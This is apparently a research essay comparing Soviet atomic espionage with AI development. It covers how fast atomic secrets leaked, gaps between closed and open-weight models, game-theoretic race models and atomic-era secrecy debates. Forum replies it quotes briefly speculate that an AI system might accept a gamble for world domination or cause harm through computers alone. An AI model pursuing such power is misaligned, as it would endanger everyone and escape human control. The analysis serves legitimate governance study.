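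Hanson was right that the project's secrecy was unusual. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told President Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the budget before a congressional committee. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the early money therefore came from funds that Roosevelt could spend at his discretion, and officials rebuffed members of Congress who tried to investigate. In peacetime, a government would struggle to hide a project of that size from its legislature.

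But this objection is weaker than it seems. Wartime secrecy failed to keep out Soviet spies, and nearly all of the 49 months fell after the war, when the United States had already published an official history of the project. If the lead had depended mainly on secrecy, it should have been much shorter. Hanson's point is more troubling for an AI project whose lead consists mainly of ideas and software, because nothing else would hold rivals back once the secrets were out.

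The commenter replied instead that governments had much less to gain from restricting encryption and supercomputers than they would from keeping human-level AI to themselves. This is probably true, and governments would presumably try harder to keep it, but their rivals would also try harder to steal it.

Hanson's argument about small insights seems stronger than his argument about wartime. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. His example was Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the mouse, who led a team in the 1960s that built better computer tools and used them to build still better ones. The team developed early versions of hypertext and networked computers, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive than anyone else.

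If AI develops in the same way, a secretive project will fall behind because it has cut itself off from that community. It will also have less to fear from a spy who steals one or two big ideas, because they won't be worth much on their own. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because better tools did not make his team much better at inventing tools. An AI system that could improve its own design would not have this limitation.

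### Was the American monopoly ever decisive?

The comparison also assumes that a lead like the American one was very valuable. The United States did not use its monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union or stop it from building a bomb. Some people at the time thought it should have; the mathematician John von Neumann advocated a first strike, as Miller reminded Hanson in 2008.

In the LessWrong post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be a decisive strategic advantage and that a two-year lead would not, because bombs took time to become cheap and numerous. He estimated that the bombs built during the war killed people at about the same cost as firebombing, including the cost of the Manhattan Project. By 1950, the United States had more than 100 bombs, and nuclear bombing was by his estimate about ten times cheaper than firebombing.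 He asked people who knew the history to correct him.

Several people who replied thought the monopoly had been much weaker than this. The United States had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948, and one of them, citing a book by Schlosser, put the number at barely a dozen, most of them unusable because nobody had maintained them. The B-29s that had to carry the bombs were slow, and the new jet fighters could shoot them down. The Soviet army could have responded by invading Western Europe. In Grace's discussion, one reader added that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would probably not have broken it.

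The best reply is that the American stockpile was small because the United States had chosen not to exploit its monopoly. A defender of Christiano's view argued that if the country had kept up wartime production and kept its bombers ready, a dozen working bombs aimed at Moscow and the main centres of war production would have been enough to force a surrender. A sceptic pointed out that the United States would also have had to stop every other country from building a bomb. In 1968 the CIA was still saying that Israel might start a nuclear weapons programme in the next several years, although Israel had apparently built a bomb in 1966. The defender answered that a dominant United States could have sent inspectors wherever it liked.

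These were forum comments, mostly from people working from general knowledge, and nobody can test what would have happened. But the sceptics seem to have the better case. In the alternative history, the United States would have had to prepare for another huge war in 1945, when most people were exhausted by the last one, and its leaders would have had to know that they had only a few years. The predictions that Gordin collected ranged from two years to never, and a government that expects its monopoly to last for 20 years has little reason to risk a war to preserve it. One of Grace's readers argued that the United States would probably not have accepted even a 50% chance of dominating the world if the other 50% was its own destruction, though an AI system with different attitudes to risk might have.

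This dispute affects how much the spies mattered. Most historians' estimates imply that the American monopoly would have lasted about five to seven years without them. If Christiano was right that four years was enough for a decisive advantage, the United States had one despite the spies and didn't use it. One of the sceptics thought it would have taken about ten years, in which case the United States would not have had a decisive advantage even without the spies. Spying deprived the United States of a decisive advantage only if the time needed was between four and seven years.

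Another reply in the same discussion rejected the comparison with AI. The United States invented the bomb in 1945 but could not mass-produce it until after 1950, whereas a developer can copy software almost as soon as it works. An AI leader would not have to wait years for a stockpile to grow, so one of the main reasons for doubting the American monopoly does not apply to AI. The leader would still need some way to turn its software into power over other countries. Two readers disagreed about how hard that would be. One thought an AI would have to move physical objects to do serious harm, and the other thought it could do plenty of harm through computers alone.

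## If secrets leak within two years, can safety work wait?

Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead of a few months might be enough to dominate the world. Ord worried that a few months would be too short to make an AI system safe. He used the atomic spies to argue against making AI more powerful first and leaving safety and control until just before it reached strong general intelligence. He says others had suggested this plan, but doesn't name them.

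He writes that even if a project raised its security to the level of Los Alamos, key ideas would leak about as fast as they did from the American and British programmes, roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. Rivals would then be only just behind, and the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety. So research on safety, control and ethics has to go on alongside research on capability.

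The Centre for the Governance of AI published this argument in November 2022, but Ord had probably worked it out years earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that he had "expertly examined the earlier period" of nuclear development, and his report converts the cost of the bomb into 2016 dollars.

### Why anyone would wait

Ord had earlier argued for leaving most direct safety research until later. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, he wrote that people are nearsighted about time. Someone who works on a distant risk may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or may struggle with a problem that later tools would make easy. He thought that specific research done then could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that it was better to start by building up money, influence and a community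 of people who care about the problem. The essay advised people on how to spend their effort and did not tell AI developers to postpone safety, but its reasoning helps explain why the plan Ord later rejected might appeal to someone.

A more recent working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comes closer to that plan. It weighs the risk of an AI catastrophe against the lives that advanced AI could save by curing disease and ageing, counting only people alive now. Under many assumptions, the best policy is to move quickly to general AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. For example, if launching immediately carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and safety work halves that risk every year, the best pause in the paper's basic model is 2.6 years. Even if safety work removes 99% of the risk each year, the best pause is nine and a half months. A developer could pause for that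 long only if its lead lasted or its rivals paused too.

### How long the atomic secrets took to leak

Ord doesn't show how he arrived at "two months to two years", but we can reconstruct it from his dates. The lag depends heavily on the date from which it is measured. The table uses his dates except for implosion. The Los Alamos work on implosion took about a year before the test, and the first leak was probably the notes Fuchs handed over in February 1945.

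| Secret | Start of the clock | Soviets learn of it | Leak lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium bomb is feasible | First calculation of a small critical mass, February 1940 | September 1941 | 19 months |
| A uranium bomb is feasible | MAUD report, July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
| A reactor can run on natural uranium | Idea of separating the uranium from the moderator, July 1939 | March 1943 | 44 months |
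| A reactor can run on natural uranium | First American experiment with a net gain of neutrons, July 1942 | March 1943 | 8 months |
| A reactor can make plutonium for a bomb | Theory, May 1940 | March 1943 | 34 months |
| A reactor can make plutonium for a bomb | Americans isolate plutonium, early 1941 | March 1943 | about 2 years |
| Implosion | Los Alamos turns to it in earnest, summer 1944 | February 1945 | about 7 months |

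Ord's two-month figure must refer to the MAUD report, and his two-year figure seems to refer to plutonium, counted from when the Americans isolated it. If he had counted from the original ideas, the lags for the first three secrets in the table would have ranged from 19 months to nearly four years. His starting point is reasonable, because a rival gains little from hearing about one untested idea among many. But the two-month figure is uncertain, since the MAUD leak may have taken as long as five months.

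The long lags also reflect how late the Soviets started looking. According to Ord, their first atomic spying, in 1940, targeted Germany, and Fuchs became an agent only in August 1941. For nearly half of the 34 months it took the plutonium idea to leak, Moscow had hardly anyone in place to steal it. A government that already had agents inside an AI company would avoid this delay.

The leaks at either end of the range don't test the security of Los Alamos, because the MAUD papers came from a minister's office in London and the plutonium idea probably came from a laboratory in Cambridge. Implosion is the only secret in the table that leaked from Los Alamos. The first notes took about seven months to get out, and the full design took ten or eleven. Both figures fall well within Ord's range, so his claim about Los Alamos holds up, although it rests on a single secret.

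### Knowing is not building

The main weakness in the argument is the assumption that if ideas leak, rivals are only just behind. Nearly all the important ideas reached the Soviets within about two years, yet their bomb came four years after the American one.

Suppose the leader takes *a* months to turn an idea into a working system. A rival learns of the idea *k* months after the leader had it, and then takes *b* months to build its own system. The leader finishes at month *a* and the rival at month *k* + *b*, so

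lead = *k* + *b* − *a*.

For the plutonium bomb, the Americans took 62 months to get from the idea to a test (*a*, May 1940 to July 1945). The idea leaked to the Soviets after 34 months (*k*), and they took another 77 months to test their own bomb (*b*, March 1943 to August 1949). The American lead was therefore 34 + 77 − 62 = 49 months. The Soviets took 15 months longer than the Americans, even though they were copying a design that worked. By this arithmetic, an instant leak in 1940 would have cut the lead to 15 months, but the Soviet Union would probably have spent much of the extra time waiting for uranium.

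Ord's rivals are "only just behind" if the leak lag is short and *b* is close to *a*. Whether that is true of AI depends mostly on compute. If a developer takes three months to turn an idea into a trained model, and the idea leaks after six months, a rival with equally good staff and as much compute will finish six months behind. A rival with only a quarter of the compute, whose training run therefore takes four times as long, will finish 15 months behind. A thief who copies the finished model's weights skips the training.

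For AI, the delay between learning how to build a system and having one would disappear once a rival had similar compute and was already trying to build the same thing, or once it could steal the weights. The Soviet Union in 1945 had no equivalent of either advantage.

The upper end of the range is also a problem, because two years is hardly "almost no lead time". If an equally well-equipped rival learned of a crucial idea two years late, the leader would have two years for safety work. A rival also needs all the essential ideas, so the one that leaks last could determine the lead. The Soviets knew from the MAUD report that a bomb was feasible, but they didn't learn of the easier way to get material for one until about 18 months later.

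Ord could have answered this with other parts of his history, which show that rivals often have the same idea independently. German scientists worked out the plutonium route in July 1940, two months after the Americans, and British scientists did so early in 1941. After news of fission came out in January 1939, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each realised within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. There were exceptions. The Americans, for example, failed for two years to see that a uranium bomb needed fast neutrons. Still, even an AI developer with no spies on its staff would be unwise to assume that no rival will think of its best idea within two years.

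### Was the Soviet Union a special case?

The main objection, which Ord raises himself, is that only the Soviets had this much success at spying, and the conditions that helped them may not recur. They had invested heavily in spy networks, and communist societies supplied them with willing recruits. By one estimate, about 150 people belonged to communist cells at Cambridge University alone.

He concedes that this has some merit but answers, explicitly as a guess, that spying will remain very effective for those who choose to use it and very hard to defend against. He adds in a note that new ideological commitments, such as a belief in openness in technology, might encourage leaks as communism did.

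The war offers little evidence either way. The Americans and British were partners, so they did not need to spy on each other, and they spied surprisingly little on the German project. German and Japanese spies seem to have achieved little, though records of their efforts are hard to find. The Soviet Union is the only country that we know tried hard and succeeded.

Ord also argues that if top-secret committees leaked in wartime, a company in peacetime would probably leak more. This is plausible, but the war also helped the spies. The Soviet Union was an ally, and the United States was sending it vast amounts of goods and industrial information under the Lend-Lease programme. The Soviets called their stolen material "Super Lend-Lease" and flew it out through the airfield used for Lend-Lease shipments. An AI company would be unlikely to give a rival power that kind of cover.

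### How far behind are rival AI models?

We can now compare Ord's range with the actual gaps between AI models. Most measurements compare the best closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers, with the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

The research group Epoch AI did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many ability tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model, found the most recent date when the best model in the world had not been significantly better, and counted the days since. The average gap was four months. The average rose to six months when the open-weight model had to score higher. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

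Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and got similar results. For each open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, was 130 days behind when it came out, and several other flagship models were about two to six months behind. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

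These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The gap is also larger for some skills, such as cybersecurity, which Barry measured in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The leading companies also have unreleased models, so they may have reached each score earlier than the public record suggests.

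On the other hand, a leader has to worry about its nearest rival, which is usually another closed developer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and that Google's best model tied with another Anthropic model. The top companies had almost no lead over one another to use for safety work.

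All these gaps are near or below the bottom of Ord's range, and far shorter than the 49-month American atomic monopoly. They support his view that an AI lead would be short, but they don't measure spying, because developers also catch up by reading published research, having the same ideas independently and training their models on a rival's outputs. Zaidi and Dafoe list AI research's greater openness and lower barriers to entry among its differences from early nuclear technology.

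Publication doesn't always help a rival quickly. American physicists published the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, in 1940, but the Soviets found the article useful only three years later, after their spies had told them about plutonium. An AI company would be unlikely to overlook a rival's important paper for that long. To find out how much of today's gap is due to spying, we would need to know when a developer learned of a method and from whom. The KGB's files provide this kind of evidence about the bomb.

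### How early is early enough?

In his 2014 essay, Ord mentioned a limit on waiting that he called serial depth. Some research has stages that must be done in order, so adding people at the end does not speed it up much. If safety research needs *S* months of such work, and the leader can hold its finished system back for *L* months before a rival catches up, the research must start at least *S* − *L* months before the system is ready.

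Ord was unsure how large *S* would be, but examples from business suggested a couple of years at most. If safety work took 24 months, a developer with a four-month lead would have to start it 20 months before its system was ready. A developer with a 49-month lead, like the American lead over the Soviet Union, could start after its system was finished and still have 25 months to spare.

The developer would also need to know when its system will be ready. In 2014 Ord cited a survey of experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent of them. With forecasts ten years apart, nobody can safely plan to start safety work 20 months before the system is finished.

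Ord's conclusion therefore seems right, but a better reason for it than espionage is the short gaps between today's developers, which would rule out the plan even if none of them had ever stolen anything. The best remaining argument for waiting is that some safety problems may be much easier to study in more advanced systems. That is a good reason to leave some of the work until late, but the rest can start now. If the results of early work are published or leak, they can also help whichever developer finishes first, while work that the leader saves for its final months is of no use if another developer finishes before it.

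## Does spying make a technology race more dangerous?

A developer with a rival close behind has little time for safety work and may also choose to do less of it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021) argues that spying makes this more likely because it helps the project that is behind catch up, shows each side how far the other has got, and makes the two sides more hostile. The paper therefore argues that people who worry about an AI catastrophe should help prevent spying on AI projects, even if they don't care which project wins. The author doubts that spying would help a leader pull further ahead, unless the leader was behind in some particular area.

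The argument relies on a mathematical model of a race between AI teams. Two later models give partly different answers.

### How a narrow lead reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

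A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two teams. At enmity 0 it doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety *s*. To win, the laggard has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. That is also its chance of success, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard will cut corners to win if

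*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore stay ahead only if it keeps its safety at or below Δ/*e*. It has no reason to go lower, so it chooses exactly Δ/*e*, or complete safety if the gap is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If spies help the laggard halve the gap to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. If the spying also raises enmity to its maximum of 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Most of the extra danger in this example comes from the narrower gap.

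Stolen methods could also bring new teams into the race. Extra teams make the race more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities. For example, if enmity is at its maximum and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

### Is it safer not to know?

The model gives less support to the essay's claim that knowing a rival's progress is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compared races that differ in how much the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to two teams and gives the average chance of disaster.

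| Enmity | *μ* | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. A developer with working systems knows much more, so only the last two columns are relevant to spying.

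The two cases differ because teams take risks for different reasons. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, because its rival is probably ahead. The winner therefore takes large risks only if both teams have low capability, which becomes rare as *μ* grows. When each team knows both capabilities, the leader takes large risks if its rival is close behind, however capable both teams are.

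In this model, spies who only report on a rival's progress sometimes make the race safer. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 56% to 42% if both teams learn each other's true progress.

Real spying is often one-sided, and the victim may not notice it. If the laggard's spying cuts the gap in the earlier example from 0.4 to 0.2 but the leader still believes it is 0.4, the leader keeps its safety level at 0.5. The laggard can then win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning this way is worth about 0.3 to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.1, so the laggard builds the AI first. The chance of disaster is about 70%, slightly lower than the 75% when both sides know about the theft.

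The dangers the essay describes therefore don't all arise at the same time. An unnoticed theft narrows the gap, but the leader doesn't become more hostile or cut corners out of fear until it finds out. After the war, for example, the United States did not know that the Soviet Union had the design of its bomb.

### When a close race is safer

In the model above, each team makes only one choice about safety before the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states choose repeatedly. In each period, a state can deploy the best version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off and learn more. Its knowledge grows by chance, so a state that is behind may catch up. A state that fully masters the technology can deploy it with no risk of disaster.

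Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are nearly level have a fair chance of winning honestly, so they won't risk being caught cheating. Runners who are far behind give up, but one who is only somewhat behind can still win, though only by cheating.

A laggard will deploy technology it barely understands if it hates the idea of losing and the technology has a decent chance of working. If it catches up before deploying, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the risk to everyone falls. But a laggard with moderate enmity or poor technology will wait. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous, because the former laggard now thinks deploying is worthwhile.

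On this account, a theft could prevent a disaster by giving a desperate laggard a safer way to compete. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* discusses an early version of the model and accepts this possibility, but argues that the extra enmity caused by spying would outweigh the benefit. This reply is not very convincing, because catching up helps only when enmity is already high, and spying can't raise it much further then.

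A better reason to doubt that theft would help is that a laggard may become more careful if it steals enough to catch up, but reckless if it steals only enough to have a chance. Stafford and colleagues similarly warn that if great powers couldn't keep secrets from each other, incapable laggards would become capable, and a state with a temporary advantage would want to use it before it disappeared. Nobody planning or trying to prevent a theft could be confident which effect would be larger. Stafford and colleagues advise against treating their results as a general case for narrowing or widening the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

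### Early and late in a race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the structure of Armstrong's model but added luck. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores (capability minus safety), the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If the first state's score is 0.2 higher, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the original model.

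When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, so both states are careful. The danger usually rises as the race becomes more decisive. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, when *m* is below about 6, the race is safer if both states know each other's capabilities. When *m* is higher, it is safer if each state knows only its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think races are less decisive early on, when researchers don't yet know what will work. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the critical mass of uranium-235 ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, British and American officials knew roughly what a bomb would take, and extra effort had a much more predictable effect. If this is right, news of a rival's progress is more likely to calm a race in its early stages and to intensify it near the end.

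They liken the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability to a world where spies make secrets impossible to keep. But a spy usually informs one side about the other, and the side being spied on may not know it. None of these models includes a state's decision whether to spy, which Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested as a subject for future research in their August 2023 draft.

They also cite the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not been in a hurry to launch an American satellite, but he now made it a priority, and the United States put one into orbit four months later. The launch of Sputnik made it obvious that the two countries were close, and the race sped up.

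That same month, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 such missiles, while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might not have raced if it had known the truth.

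The dates make this doubtful, or at least incomplete. The false belief may well have started the programme, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built the great majority of them after learning that it was ahead.

### Sabotage, war and other moves

A reader of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objected that real rivals can do much more than choose how careful to be. A government that thought another country was about to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI might sabotage the project, cut off its supplies or start a war, even a nuclear one. Companies can use underhanded tactics too, and a government outside the race might intervene. The reader thought a model could fail completely if it left out even one important move.

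The essayist answered that anyone this sceptical could hardly make any guesses about the future. The reader replied that only game theory was this fragile, and that other kinds of evidence might still be convincing.

Much in the early atomic age supports the reader's objection. While the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons, several American generals, including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy.

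Zaidi and Dafoe think that overconfidence, along with war-weariness, may have helped prevent an American attack on the Soviet Union. Many officials were so sure of the American lead that they opposed setting up a system to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that reliable news of Soviet progress could have triggered a war. If so, a well-placed American spy in the Soviet project might have done enormous harm.

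The same reader also pointed out that a large lead encourages a project to be careful only if the project knows it has one. Without spies or another source of information, it would have to assume that its rivals were at least as far along. The author replied that a project could keep its methods secret while letting others see what it had achieved. The reader then asked how anyone would get rivals to disclose their achievements honestly.

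AI companies already reveal some of what they can do, because anyone can test the models they release. But they do not have to reveal what their unreleased models can do, and those models matter most in a close race. The American and Soviet governments had a harder version of this problem in 1946, when they were discussing whether to put atomic energy under international control.

### Nunn May and the Baruch Plan

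In December 1945 Stalin agreed to the creation of a United Nations commission on atomic energy. News of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, and Alan Nunn May's spying in Canada became public that year. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the commission. Under the plan, an international authority would gradually take control of atomic energy, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

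*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* uses this episode to show how spying increases enmity, and suggests that Nunn May's exposure may have made an agreement less likely. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the news sharply reduced support for international control among both the public and officials. People worried about losing the "atomic secret", and the military found it easier to win support for its views. Even atomic scientists became less willing to back international control, as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate those at Oak Ridge. General Groves, who gained influence from the scare, may have been the confidential source behind the reports.

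But the spies probably did not prevent a deal, because there was very little chance of one. Historians disagree about how much the revelations affected American policy, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed anyway, for several reasons. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to one that required substantial American concessions. The two governments were also quarrelling about Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran.

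The talks also show why honest disclosure is difficult. The Baruch Plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would have had to give up both at once. Inspectors could have reassured the Americans about the Soviet programme, but they would also have found targets for American bombers.

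Nunn May's exposure is good evidence that spying damages trust, but it only weakly supports the claim that losing trust changes the outcome. The loss of trust might matter more in a race where the two sides were close to an agreement.

### The race against a German bomb

The other historical case suggests that too little spying can also be dangerous. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. But in June 1942, when the Americans had barely started building their plants, the German government decided against an all-out effort. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and it needed the workers and materials for other weapons.

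Because Britain and the United States spied so little on the German project, most of their scientists went on racing a rival that had largely dropped out. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt had helped to start the American programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that *Newsweek* quoted him in 1947 as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

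Some writers on AI risk take this as a warning that the United States might start a crash programme to build powerful AI because it believes China has one, and then discover that China does not. They want governments to find out first, for example by tracking computing power, noticing when leading researchers stop publishing and, if necessary, spying. This advice conflicts with the essay's general opposition to espionage.

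The claim that better spying would have prevented the American bomb is harder to support. Einstein wrote his letter nearly three years before Germany decided against a major bomb program. A British or American spy who reported in 1940 that German scientists had thought of the plutonium route would have confirmed fears of a German bomb. Spying could have calmed the race only from the summer of 1942, and only if the Allies believed that Germany would not reverse its decision.

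The news that Germany had no bomb programme made almost no difference when it reached Los Alamos. The physicist Joseph Rotblat heard it from a British colleague in late 1944. With no German bomb to deter, he left the Manhattan Project, the only scientist to resign for this reason. By then the project was enormous, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

The physicist Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Later calculations made this look extremely unlikely, but Stafford and colleagues write that some physicists remained worried until the first atomic test. They attribute the decision to go ahead with the test partly to fear of a German bomb. That fear may explain why the project existed, but it cannot explain the decision to test, because Germany had surrendered in May 1945, more than two months earlier.

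### When knowledge calms a race

Both the models and the history suggest that news of a rival's progress is calming when it shows that the rival is far behind or isn't racing at all, but only if it arrives early. An accurate report from Berlin in the summer of 1942 might have changed some minds in the United States, but the same news in 1944 persuaded only one man to leave the Manhattan Project. The American missile programme had likewise become hard to stop by 1961.

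A race is more likely to intensify when a competitor learns that a rival is close, especially near the end, when a small advantage could decide who wins. This knowledge is also dangerous if the leader still has time to attack its rival. Both conditions could apply to AI if one government discovered that another was a few months from building a system that could give it a decisive strategic advantage.

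Unlike watching a rival's progress, stealing methods or model weights narrows the gap, and the essay is probably right to oppose it whichever side gains. The exception is a laggard that would otherwise gamble on a system it barely understood, but outsiders would struggle to recognise that case in time. The essay goes too far, though, in opposing all espionage. A government that spied only to find out whether a rival had a crash programme might avoid starting one of its own. But a rival that discovered the spy could not know that he was looking only for that.

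## What did atomic secrecy protect, and what did it cost?

Before any government asked them to, atomic physicists tried to keep their ideas from rivals by sharing them with fewer people. The American government later did the same on an enormous scale. Writers on AI have used the results to argue both for and against secrecy.

### Szilard's campaign

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission showed how one could work. He applied for a patent in 1934 and asked the British government to keep it secret. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that he thought Szilard hoped British officials would notice the idea and pay for experiments, which they did not do.

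Grace was researching Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. People had cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk, and MIRI wanted to know whether this was true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings. She was less sure than Wellerstein about what the patent was for, but agreed that it achieved very little.

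Szilard's later efforts achieved more. When news of fission came out in January 1939, he asked physicists in several countries not to publish on chain reactions. The Americans, British and Danes he approached agreed, some reluctantly. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and his team published two papers in *Nature* that spring. The second reported an average of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. A week after the second paper, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and set up a project in the war office.

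Grace concluded that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. The timing supports her, at least for Germany. But Szilard had already detected the extra neutrons with a small apparatus, so other laboratories would probably have done so before long. Withholding the publication might have delayed the programmes by months, but hardly by years.

Szilard's best-known success was talking Enrico Fermi out of publishing his finding that graphite would work as a moderator in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and had given up on it. They relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. If Fermi had published, the Germans might have discovered their mistake.

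Ord points out a difficulty with this story. Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. A paper by Fermi, who had just won the Nobel Prize, would have been harder to miss, but we can't be sure it would have changed anything.

In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper proposing what is now called plutonium as an explosive, and asked whether he should publish it. Turner waited at Szilard's request. German scientists had the same idea two months later, so the delay gained nothing against Germany. It did keep the idea from the Soviet Union until spies supplied it, though Szilard had not been trying to keep it from the Soviets.

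Grace thought Szilard had probably slowed the German project somewhat, though this may not have mattered because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

### Why one refusal was enough

Szilard's trouble with Joliot-Curie is a good example of what Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse in 2016. If several groups can each release a piece of information, the most optimistic group decides whether it comes out. Suppose publication would be harmful, and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. With one group, the chance of publication is 10%. With five groups judging independently, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and with ten it is 65%.

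*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that a paper by Bostrom and others may be why many people who worry about AI catastrophe presume that secrecy is best. But Bostrom and his co-authors argued only that a group should give some weight to what other groups think. If most groups wrongly favour secrecy, going along with them is a mistake too.

### Bohr's case for openness

Niels Bohr, the most famous physicist of the time after Einstein, opposed Szilard's push for secrecy on principle. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* that calls for much stricter security at AI companies, quotes Richard Rhodes's account of an evening in 1939 when Szilard, Edward Teller and others tried to persuade Bohr. They feared that the Nazis would use published results to build a bomb. Bohr replied that nobody would ever succeed in producing nuclear energy and that physicists must never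 accept secrecy.

Bohr was wrong about nuclear energy, and the essay uses the scene to suggest that AI researchers who dismiss security are making the same mistake. But Bohr also believed, regardless of the physics, that the world could make progress only if science was completely open and stood above national disputes.

By 1944 Bohr knew the Americans would succeed in building the bomb, and he proposed telling the Soviet Union about it before anyone used it, hoping to avoid an arms race. He persuaded Roosevelt but not Churchill, who thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. Ord argues that the plan would have given away little, because Soviet spies already had access to the secrets. That was true by the summer of 1945, but not quite true a year earlier, when Bohr put his plan to Roosevelt and the implosion design had not yet leaked.

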